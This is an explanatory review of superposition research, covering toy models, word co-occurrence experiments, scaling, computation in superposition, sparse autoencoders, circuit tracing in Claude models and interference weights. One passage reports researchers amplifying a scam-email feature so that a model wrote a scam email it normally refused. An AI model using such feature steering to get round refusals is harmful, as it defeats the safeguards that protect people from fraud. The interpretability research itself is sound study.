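A steadily shrinking error would justify using the toy model's assumptions for tasks that can tolerate the remaining error, such as finding a direction that partly suppresses an unwanted behavior. But the average error can be small even when a rare feature has been missed, so a small error wouldn't justify claiming that a model lacks a certain kind of feature.

Another difficulty with measurement in this field is that a sparse autoencoder is built on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions, so its findings are not an independent test of that assumption. A pressure gauge, by contrast, works whether or not molecules attract one another. Researchers can avoid some of the circularity by measuring things that do not require a dictionary of features, such as how much a model's loss rises when they remove a connection. They can also train a transformer on artificial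 text whose structure they chose, then compare that structure with what the autoencoder finds.

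## What happens when the toy assumptions are relaxed

Researchers have relaxed all seven of the toy model's simplifying assumptions, though seldom one at a time. The model's main results are that sparse features share dimensions, that the ReLU filters out most of the interference, and that the shared directions form regular shapes such as pentagons. If these results held after each change, the Galilean plan would look sound. None of the researchers uses Weisberg's terms, so it takes some interpretation to decide which reading of toy models a finding supports.

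Theorists now understand the regular shapes well, at least within the toy model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that when a network uses its full capacity, its features separate into groups, each in its own part of the space, and spread out evenly within their group. But the shapes depend on details of the network, even without more realistic data. According to Shi and colleagues, a version with a quadratic objective tends to form one large block in cases where the ReLU version forms several small shapes.

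### Words that occur together

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) kept the 2022 network but replaced its artificial data with text from Wikipedia. They chose the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out prepositions and words like "the", and recorded which of them appeared in each run of 20 lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million training examples, each a list of 10,000 ones and zeros. Each word counts as a feature, so the researchers still know what the network should recover. But the features are no longer independent, and because some words are much more common than others, they are not equally sparse either.

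Before the ReLU, the network's output for feature i is

‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

The first term comes from the feature itself and the second is interference. If features are independent, the interference is unrelated to xᵢ, so the network can at best filter it out. If they are correlated, the other active features are evidence about xᵢ, so interference can make the output more accurate.

Suppose four words always occur together, and the network stores all of them in one dimension with a weight of 1/2 each. Each word then contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to every output, including its own. When the four words occur, each output is 4 × 1/4 = 1, which is correct, although three quarters of it is interference from the other three words. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

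Projection also needs smaller weights than filtering. The squared weights in the example add up to 4 × 1/4 = 1. In general, a network that filters interference needs a direction of length about 1 for each feature, so its squared weights add up to roughly d, the number of features it represents. If the data vary mainly along m directions, the network can instead project onto those directions, with squared weights that add up to exactly m. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 for filtering every word and 200 for projection. Language models usually train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favors the solution with the smaller total.

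The trained networks fit this argument. With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters such as verbs, names and sports terms. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back. Within a cluster of science words, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed their own smaller groups, even though the network reconstructed many of these words badly. A sensible-looking map of features therefore doesn't prove that the network represents each feature accurately.

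In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months of the year formed a circle in calendar order. In text, January appears near February and December more often than near August, and correlations that follow a cycle like this produce a circle in the two main directions of variation. If the months sit 30 degrees apart, neighboring months overlap by 0.87 (for directions of length 1) and months half a year apart by −1. "Christmas" lies on the same side as "December", so the word "December" raises the output for "Christmas". A passage that mentions all twelve months hardly affects that output, because their contributions nearly cancel. Evenly spaced months form a regular polygon, like the 2022 pentagons, but the data fix their order, whereas any feature could take any corner of a pentagon.

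Real text never fits exactly into a few dimensions, so the network still needs its ReLU. In the four-word example, let the squared length of each direction be 1/3 and each bias −1/3. The four words together still give 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, but one word alone gives 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 for all four outputs. The network raises no false alarms, but it misses a word that appears without the words that usually accompany it. Words connected with the Beatles behaved similarly. On new text, the network accounted for more than half of the variance in "Beatles" and in the band members' surnames, but it hardly registered these words when the researchers presented each one alone.

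How much of the original account still holds depends on the word and the width of the network. At 800 dimensions, by the researchers' standard, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. Filtering was therefore still essential for most of the words the network represented reasonably well. Shapes from the original account can also reappear. With twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in antipodal pairs when it had six to ten. With twelve dimensions, every feature had a direction perpendicular to the others.

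When features were no longer independent, they still shared dimensions and filtering still occurred. But where correlations were strong and dimensions were few, clusters and circles replaced the polytopes. The rule that features which often occur together should move toward perpendicular directions also failed in those cases. Elhage and colleagues had found support for the rule in 2022, but they used simpler correlations that left too much separate variation for a few dimensions to capture.

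This mostly supports the Galilean reading. The network and the loss stayed the same, and more realistic data brought the results closer to what researchers see in language models. The earlier calculation with two features already implied that features should point the same way if they occur together often enough. But Knuuttila and Morgan's warning about recomposing also applies, because interference went from purely harmful to partly useful. The experiment gives little support to keeping two incompatible models, since one trained network uses both mechanisms, sometimes for the same word. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no full mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

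### Two ways to get a circle

The circle of months is also relevant to another assumption, that each feature is a single number along a single direction. Prieto and colleagues defined the months as twelve separate on-or-off features, and compression alone arranged them in a circle. A circle is therefore not enough to show that a feature has more than one dimension. Some researchers had drawn that conclusion from the circles for months and days of the week that Engels and colleagues described in language models in 2025.

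Other circles and maps need a different explanation. The same team trained a network to predict whether one of the 1,000 largest American cities lies in a given direction, such as north or south-west, from another. Every pair of cities occurred together equally often, so there were no correlations to exploit. The network still placed the cities on a map. A linear probe (a simple decoder trained to read one property) explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities it had not seen before. Replacing everything except the coordinate directions, over 90% of the dimensions, with average values reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%. Removing only the coordinate directions reduced it to 22%.

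Prieto and colleagues call a coordinate like this a value-coding feature. An ordinary feature codes for presence, so a larger value means that the property is more strongly present, whereas doubling a city's longitude moves the city somewhere else. The two kinds of feature can look identical on a plot, but researchers can compare the arrangement with how often the features occur together. If the arrangement matches those frequencies, as it does for the months, compression may fully explain it.

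The assumption of one-dimensional features has therefore survived one apparent counterexample but may fail for others. Shi and colleagues note that existing evidence of curved and multidimensional representations in language models does not show how common they are. This case best fits the third view of toy models, because changing a parameter in the 2022 model cannot turn a feature that marks presence into one that gives a coordinate. Researchers had to decide afresh what a feature is, which is what Knuuttila and Morgan call concretizing. The case is weaker evidence for permanent pluralism, because the two competing accounts of the months make different predictions and a good test could eliminate one.

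### Width, word frequency and loss

Loss falls predictably as language models get larger, a pattern known as a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, asked whether superposition could explain this. They used the toy model with up to 10,240 features and dropped the assumption that all features are equally sparse. In their main experiments, the i-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, so frequency falls faster with rank when α is larger.

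Changing the weight decay controlled how much superposition the network developed. With strong decay, a network of width m represented roughly the m most common features and dropped the others. The loss then came almost entirely from the dropped features and fell in proportion to 1/m^(α−1), where α is the exponent of the power law that the feature frequencies followed. At α = 1.2, doubling the width would lower the loss by only 13%. The loss did not follow a power law when the feature frequencies had some other distribution.

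For strong superposition, the team reversed the decay so that it pushed every direction toward length 1. All features then had a direction, and the loss came from overlaps between them. Many directions packed evenly into m dimensions have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. This held for a wide range of frequency patterns. The exponent changed, to roughly 2(α − 1), only when common features dominated heavily, with α above about 1.5.

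Weight decay seems to have opposite effects here and in the bag-of-words experiment, where it encouraged features to overlap. A plausible explanation is that in both cases it penalizes giving every feature a full-length direction. A network can reduce the penalty by merging features if they are correlated, but if they are independent it has to drop some.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and looked at the language-model head, the final table of weights that turns activations into a score for each token. The squared overlaps between its rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04), so doubling the width would cut it by about 47%, compared with the 50% that the toy model predicts.

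Luo and Chua's third procedure calls for a number derived from a toy model and compared with measurements. This result provides one, as few others about superposition do, but the test is limited. The measured exponent is about two margins of error below 1. Other theories also predict a loss that falls as 1/m, and as Shi and colleagues point out, matching exponents do not identify the mechanism. The features compared are tokens, which researchers can list, not the abstract features that interpretability research mainly aims to find. The researchers measured overlaps only in the last step of each model, but the loss also depends on all the transformer layers before it. They suggest that the losses from these two sources may shrink at similar rates, but they do not know how the loss from the earlier layers depends on depth.

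The original result survived here in a useful form, although it did not involve the regular shapes. Liu and colleagues left out the transformer layers to study representation rather than prediction. That looks more like minimalist idealization than either of the two main readings. They isolated one cause, the geometry of overlapping directions, and argued that it produces the same pattern in very different systems. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly says that the toy model's assumptions help to isolate geometry, but that a calculation for a single bottleneck does not explain a whole deep network.

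### From copying to computing

The copying task may be the toy model's most serious simplification. The absolute-value network of 2022 was a first step beyond it. In 2024, Kaarel Hänni and colleagues designed a network by hand for a harder task, which Shi and colleagues describe. The network receives many on-or-off features and has to make available the AND of every pair, a new feature that is on only when both members of the pair are on.

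Each neuron in this design receives a random selection of the features, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1, so it stays at zero unless at least two of its features are on. To test whether features A and B are both on, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both. If both features are on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If A is on but B is off, a neuron in this group fires only when another active feature is connected to it, which is rare as long as few features are active and there are enough neurons.

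For a fixed number of active features, the necessary width grows only as a power of log d, where d is the number of features, while the number of feature pairs grows as d². But the guarantee is purely theoretical. For a million features, the formula gives about 25 billion neurons, ignoring constants. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width grows roughly as the square root of d.

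Superposition extends to computation in principle, but a network can compute far fewer features than it can store. A layer of width m can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with m. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved in 2024 that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network with a fixed number of layers of width m can compute only about m²/log m features if it must handle every task in the family.

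Training may not find such solutions, and the first promising example was misleading. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The obvious strategy is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the others. When active, an ignored input has an average loss of 1/6, so the average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better, as if it were computing 100 functions with 50 neurons, but the team suspected that this might not be quite the same as computation in superposition.

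They were right to be careful. Their network first turned each input into a random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a path around the neurons carried these directions straight to the output. Random directions in such a space typically overlap by about 0.03, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the neurons' task was equivalent to producing

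y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a table of corrections for these leaks. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious strategy on sparse inputs. A network trained with the leaks lost its advantage as soon as they continued its training without them. Making M larger improved the loss, up to a point. The network had probably gained its advantage by correcting leaks, although Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out how.

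Stefan Heimersheim, who took part in both studies, then found a version that does seem to compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the path around the neurons and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. An error of 1 on one output adds about as much to the squared loss as errors of 0.7 on two outputs (1 against 0.98). Under fourth powers it adds about twice as much (1 against 0.48), so training more strongly favors spreading errors across outputs.

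When trained on squared error, the network still computed the outputs for half of the inputs and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and every other exponent above 2 that the researchers tried had the same effect. Each input activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 of these sets. When the researchers copied one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the network's strongest output always switched to that of the second input. A reconstruction with these sets and only three adjustable numbers came within 13% of the trained network's loss, whereas the loss of the obvious strategy was 28 times as high. The network consistently underestimates its outputs, which limits the damage from interference.

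This experiment also relaxes the assumption that one weight matrix both stores and reads features, an assumption that proves fairly harmless here. The network could learn any readout, but it read each feature from nearly the same neurons that encoded it. Forcing the readout to be a scaled inverse of the encoder from the start of training raised the loss by only 5%.

Changing the task from copying to computing stopped the network from sharing dimensions, but changing the loss as well restored the sharing. The absolute-value network had shared neurons even under squared error, perhaps because it had a second ReLU at its output to remove interference, which the 50-neuron network lacks. This supports Rice's point that a model's assumptions work together, because someone who relaxed only one of them here would have concluded that networks do not compute in superposition. Language models train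 on yet another loss, so whether they compute in superposition remains an open question.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ask whether their result extends to deeper networks, which is a Galilean aim. They also plan to test interpretability methods on their small network, because people already understand how it works. It could stay in use as a test case whether or not the result extends.

### Five dimensions and thousands

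The toy model also lacks depth and attention. Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to output the words that had appeared so far in a text, and it too formed clusters of related words and a circle of months. So these patterns do not depend on the toy model's simple architecture, though the transformer's task was still a form of recall.

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) retrained the 2022 model with 5 and with 20 dimensions and compared it with four transformer language models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how much the sign of one dimension, positive or negative, reveals about the sign of another. The measure runs from 0 bits when the signs are unrelated to 1 bit when one sign always determines the other.

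| | Toy model, 5 dimensions | Toy model, 20 dimensions | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information shared by two signs, on average (bits) | 0.043–0.071 | 0.0056–0.0063 | 0.0005–0.0036 |
| Average overlap between feature directions | 0.33–0.35 | 0.05–0.07 | Unknown |
| Features per dimension | 3.2–4.1 | 2.2–2.5 | Unknown |

Dimensions in the smallest toy networks are at least ten times as strongly coupled as in real transformers. In toy networks with 20 dimensions, most of the difference is gone. Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that the coupling comes from the tightness of the bottleneck and is not a fixed property of the architecture.

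The researchers say that their findings do not refute superposition, and language models may still have a lot of it. A network with thousands of dimensions can spread each feature thinly over many of them, so that any two dimensions are almost unrelated while many feature directions still overlap. The last two entries in the first column matter most for judging how much superposition a model has, but nobody can fill them in for a language model without a list of its features.

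This result changed in degree, since the wider toy networks behaved more like real systems. The comparison is similar to Luo and Chua's first procedure but less controlled, because the networks differed in the number and sparsity of their features as well as in width. It is still a practical reason not to rely on networks with two or five dimensions, which are popular because people can draw them.

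### When nobody supplies the features

The remaining assumption is that researchers know the features in advance. Sparse autoencoders are meant to work without this assumption, and researchers have tested them on toy models.

Suppose every input contains one of two colors and one of two shapes, with strengths between 0 and 1. A toy network with two dimensions stores the colors in opposite directions along one line and the shapes in opposite directions along a perpendicular line. When researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on only the network's two activations, the autoencoders have mostly found the diagonals between these four directions, which stand for combinations such as "green circle", rather than the four directions they should have found.

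This happens because the penalty that makes the autoencoder sparse is proportional to the sum of its coefficients. If green and circle both have strength 1, describing them separately gives a sum of 2, while a single direction for green circles needs a coefficient of only √2, or about 1.41. When the two strengths vary independently, the combinations still give a slightly lower sum on average, 0.94 compared with 1.

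Inputs with only a color or only a shape have the opposite effect, because representing them takes two coefficients with the diagonals but only one with the true features. For an autoencoder with exactly four directions that rebuilds the activations perfectly, the true features have a lower sparsity penalty once such inputs make up more than about 22% of the data. Success in one toy test, such as the early one by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, is therefore weak evidence of success in another with different correlations.

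The autoencoder has arguably made no mistake. The activations don't show which four properties the researcher had in mind, and if colors never appear without shapes, "green circle" is a perfectly good feature. But one of the method's main purposes is to reveal the features a network uses, and an economical description of the activations is not enough for that.

Theoretical work since then has given mixed results. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Cui and colleagues in which the best possible sparse autoencoder recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. Another result from the same year guarantees that a modified autoencoder recovers them if the activations arise in a particular way. Nobody knows whether these conditions hold in a language model, so it remains unclear whether autoencoders recover the true features there.

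Removing the assumption that researchers supply the features undermines a step-by-step plan more than any other change, because an autoencoder's penalty then partly determines what counts as a feature. This matters more when features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues propose their bag-of-words networks as a harder test for sparse autoencoders, since the words are known and their correlations come from real text. If an autoencoder merged "December" with "Christmas" in one of these networks, researchers could see the error.

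## From toy model to production model with sparse autoencoders

Researchers at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to language models, although theorists have not settled when the method recovers the true features of even a small network. Between 2023 and 2025 they moved from a single-layer transformer to models that Anthropic was selling to the public. Their work is the best-known attempt to move step by step from the 2022 toy model to realistic networks. On the Galilean reading, each step should have removed more simplifications than it added.

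### A language model with one layer

One hope in 2022 was to train a language model without superposition and simply read off its features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, explain why they gave this up. Their example is a network with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together. Each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron fires for just one feature, the network predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though the network has no superposition.

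Language models train on this kind of loss, called cross-entropy. The 2022 toy model used squared error, under which both arrangements score exactly 0.5, so the problem did not appear there.

The team instead turned to sparse autoencoders, which they applied to a language model with one attention block and one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, and looked most closely at a version with 4,096. They kept the toy model's assumptions that features are directions, that few are active at once and that features outnumber neurons, but they no longer had a list of the true features. The single layer made the problem manageable because each feature changes the scores of possible next tokens almost linearly, so researchers can see its effect directly.

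One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script; the closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from different random starting weights, had a very similar feature (correlation 0.91).

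Bricken and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that an autoencoder's features reflect only patterns in the text. First, the Arabic feature made Arabic tokens more likely, even though the autoencoder was trained without the network's outputs. Second, when they randomly shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model, most of the features either responded to a single token or made little sense.

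The 4,096 features preserved 79% of the improvement in loss that the network gets from its neurons, and 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. The researchers also found that the toy model had left out an important property of real features, which come in tight clusters that respond to similar text and have similar effects on the output. Superposition in the transformer was therefore both denser and more structured than in the toy model. The clusters in Prieto and colleagues' word networks later supported this finding.

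### Thirty-four million features

Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. Anthropic has not published the model's parameter count. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream, the running total that each transformer layer reads from and adds its output to.

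Many of the features responded to the same concept in several languages. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. The features also affected the model's behavior. Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking a stranger for money, but it wrote one when the researchers set a feature for scam emails to ten times its usual maximum.

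Some features represented intermediate steps in a calculation. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Sonnet has to identify the state as California before it can answer Sacramento. The five features with the most effect on the answer represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the question was about his team's biggest rival, the California feature had little effect. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and they found no interesting intermediate steps for some other prompts.

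This step kept the toy model's picture of sparse directions and added real depth, real text and a model that people were using. It also introduced new simplifications, since the team studied only the middle layer and trained the autoencoder on text that included none of the conversations Sonnet was built for. There were no known true features to compare the results with, so the team judged a dictionary mainly by the autoencoder's loss, which rewards accuracy and sparsity. The team describes this loss as a proxy for what they wanted and says it is unclear how to balance its two parts.

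### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

An autoencoder redescribes the activations at one point in a network but does not show how the network gets from one set of features to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used transcoders, which approximate the output of a layer of neurons from its input, using a few active features. In their version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of all later ones.

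They trained up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, another production model. When the features took over from all the neurons in the 18-layer model, its top choice of next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.)

A replacement that makes a different prediction from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining it, so the team built a separate version for each prompt. This version adds error terms, which nobody can interpret, to make up for what the features missed, and it fixes attention at the original model's pattern. Its output matches the original's exactly. Within that prompt, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, which researchers can draw as an attribution graph.

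For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows separate paths that combine at the end to give 95. One path estimates the rough size of the sum. Another uses only the last digits and has a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Suppressing the feature for the 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But suppressing the feature for the 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92.

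The error terms guarantee that the two models' outputs match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the models work the same way. A better check is to disturb both models and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but did somewhat worse on this test. This fits poorly with the Galilean reading, on which adding detail should make a model more faithful.

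Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind collaborated to replicate and extend the method, and published their work on the website Neuronpedia.

### What the dictionaries leave out

The table gives the share of activations that some recent dictionaries fail to capture. If superposition is the right account, that share should shrink over time.

| Network | Features | Share unexplained |
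|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer (2024) | 34 million | up to 35% |
| 18-layer research model, outputs of neuron layers (2025) | 10 million | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, outputs of neuron layers (2025) | 30 million | 21.7% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, middle layer (2026) | 50,000 | 13.6% |

These figures do not form a trend, because the networks and the activations that each dictionary reconstructs differ. The figures also depend on how many features may be active at once. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026), the source of the OpenLLaMA figure, reports that the error rose to about 37% when only the 250 strongest features could be active.

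Within a single network, larger dictionaries leave less unexplained, but they soon require a great deal of computing power. In Sonnet's largest dictionary, 65% of the 34 million features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million working features. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of the full number. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had.

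The part of the activations that dictionaries fail to reconstruct also matters more than its size suggests. When Claflin replaced OpenLLaMA's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions moved about three times as far as they did after a random error of the same size.

Claflin's explanation is that networks encode how features combine as well as which features are present, and that a weighted sum of separate features cannot express these combinations. Adding a component that predicted the autoencoder's error from its active features reduced the error by 23%. But about 95% of this correction was linear, and Claflin accepts that a much larger autoencoder might learn that part. Only the remaining 5% or so is direct evidence against the linear picture inherited from the toy model.

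Sometimes the errors hide almost the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. In the attribution graph, almost everything on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The dictionary had been trained on ordinary text and failed on this unusual input, but safety claims have to cover unusual inputs.

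### Explanations that hold for one prompt

An attribution graph describes one prompt, and a similar-looking prompt may need a different graph. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. Each feature that promoted "during" covered only some of the contexts, and the features in larger dictionaries were even narrower.

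Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows how this can mislead. Goodfire chose a task whose mechanism others had already worked out in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. Earlier research had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire trained a dictionary of 589,824 features, whose predictions matched the model's on 59% of tokens, and drew the graph for the 1711 prompt.

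The most influential features responded to later dates in a sequence, including one in Roman numerals. But the top feature promoted years above about 12 regardless of the starting year, so it favored 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature mattered only for starting years from 6 to 14. The dictionary may have divided the greater-than rule among many features that each cover a narrow range, though a reader of the graph for 1711 might conclude that the model contains a single general one.

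This may be partly a fact about the networks and not only a fault of the method. Without using a dictionary, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". GPT-2 Small used different circuits depending on the order of the names, and Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, was sensitive to smaller changes in wording. If one simple task has several mechanisms, a full account of a network must include them all and say when each operates. Such an account is still possible, but it would be much longer than a list of features.

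### The missing account of attention

The toy model has no attention, and neither dictionaries nor attribution graphs properly account for it. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a transformer predicts "Sally" because attention carries information forward from the earlier "Sally". Attention selects that word because it also follows "Aunt". The attribution graph holds attention fixed, so it shows that the first "Sally" leads to the second but omits why attention selected it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that researchers had already explained this behavior in much simpler models, so in this respect their method may be a step back. On multiple-choice questions, the graph also omits how the model recognized the correct answer.

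Attention is harder to analyze than neurons because it depends on pairs of features. An attention head, one of the parallel units that make up attention, scores a pair of positions in the text by multiplying what it reads at each, so every feature at one position can combine with every feature at the other. About 235 features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's dictionary are active on an average token, so one pair of tokens can involve some 55,000 pairs of features for each head.

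Franco and colleagues have made progress on this. Their method starts with an attention head that connects two words and removes small pieces of what earlier parts of the network contributed, until the head no longer connects them. The pieces it had to remove are the signals that caused the connection. A language model then tries to describe each signal, and another checks whether the description fits the contexts where the signal is strongest better than it fits random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three at 2 billion parameters. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect the method to work better in a production model.

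### Connections that nobody intended

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and had a perfect list of features, they would still need to know how the features affect one another in general to describe the whole network rather than its behavior on one prompt. Olah and colleagues argue in their July 2025 note that the toy model's central idea causes the most trouble at this step.

The virtual weight between two features measures how strongly one affects the other through the dimensions they share. In the toy model, the virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. In the earlier network with W = [1, −1], the virtual weight is 1 from each feature to its own output and −1 from each feature to the other's output. The task is to copy the input, so ideally each feature would affect only its own output. The two weights of −1 are interference weights, which exist because both features have to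 fit into one dimension.

The note gives two ways to define such weights. One defines interference as the actual weights minus the ideal ones. The other measures how the loss changes when a single virtual weight is deleted and the others are left unchanged. If each feature is active 5% of the time, deleting the weight of −1 from the second feature to the first output cuts the loss from 0.0008 to 0.0004. Deleting the weight of 1 from the first feature to its own output raises the loss to 0.0171. Although the two weights are equally large, the first increases the loss, while the output depends almost entirely on the second. The network cannot make this improvement itself because its four virtual weights depend on only two adjustable weights.

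Subtraction also makes it hard to assign weights to individual features. Suppose a network must double both features. If it multiplies the shared number x₁ − x₂ by a weight of 2, it doubles both at once, and no part of that weight belongs to only one feature. Olah and colleagues now suspect that real networks often share weights in ways that are not a simple sum of separate contributions from each feature.

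The first signs of interference weights came from the one-layer transformer in 2023. Bricken and colleagues compared the Arabic features of their two transformers and found that both features strongly promoted Arabic tokens, but their many smaller weights to other tokens were much less alike. This difference suggested interference, because one would expect both transformers to learn the smaller weights if they were useful.

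### Back to a toy model

To test whether interference could explain this pattern, Olah and colleagues went back to the 2022 network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and trained it twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, and the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other, much as in the transformers.

This was too easy, though, since one could separate the two kinds of weight by size. In the real transformer they overlapped. The researchers therefore made the toy more realistic by giving it something to compute:

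y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where A is a table of connections that they chose and v is a constant of −0.1. They put 128 features in 16 dimensions and used separate matrices for storing and reading. The features formed eight groups of 16, with about a tenth of the possible connections inside each group and none between groups. So of the 16,384 pairs of features, only about 205 had a connection that the network was supposed to learn. In the trained network, many interference weights were as large as real ones.

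The match with the transformer is weaker evidence than it looks, because Olah and colleagues knew which pattern they were trying to reproduce. They stopped training the simpler network early because this gave a closer resemblance, and they had to search for settings under which the richer one behaved as they wanted. The toy model showed that interference could produce the pattern. They ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

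The note also shows why the loss-based test does not scale. With 10 million features there are 10¹⁴ pairs to check, which would take over 3,000 years at a thousand tests a second. The note raises the concern that billions of features may eventually be needed, and a billion would mean 10¹⁸ pairs.

Some substitutes need less compute. Ameisen and colleagues had already given more weight to connections between features that are often active together, which removed many of the strange connections. But a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active alongside it, so this filter also discards real connections. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes training the replacement to have few connections from the start. That makes the replacement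 easier to read as a whole, but the original model may not rely on the same few connections.

Olah and colleagues think that interference weights "may be the fundamental bottleneck" for analyzing a whole model. They suggest that safety researchers looking for deliberate deception can perhaps ignore these weights, since a network gains nothing from them, but they are not fully convinced. There is good reason for doubt, because interference may be one cause of adversarial examples, and an attacker can exploit a connection whether or not it helps the network.

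### Up again, as far as one layer

The next step was to find interference weights in a trained language model and measure the harm they cause. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, used a one-layer transformer with 1,024 neurons and 2.9 million parameters. They left out biases and normalization (a step that rescales activations) to keep the paths through it simple. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features and wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total, which is over a hundred times the number of parameters in the network.

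In the capitalized word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the correct token after "IN" is "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Other parts of the network usually outweigh it, so there was little pressure during training to remove it.

This is better evidence than the toy model could give, because the researchers did not choose the connection and they measured its harm on real text. The result also doesn't depend on a dictionary being right, because both ends of the connection are tokens, which anyone can list.

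Turner and colleagues then tried to remove the interference and interpret what was left. They ranked the virtual weights by how much each one changed the model's predictions. Deleting the bottom 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, and cutting down to the original number of parameters seriously hurt the model's performance.

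A better ranking would probably not help much. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights were useful on average. Many of these were barely useful, and Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit. That would still leave about 8 million weights, nearly three times the size of the original network, and the estimate does not account for the combined effect of removing many weights at once. They conclude that identifying interference is "necessary but not sufficient" for interpreting a whole network. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same network might look much simpler when described in other units.

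### Slow progress or a change of aim?

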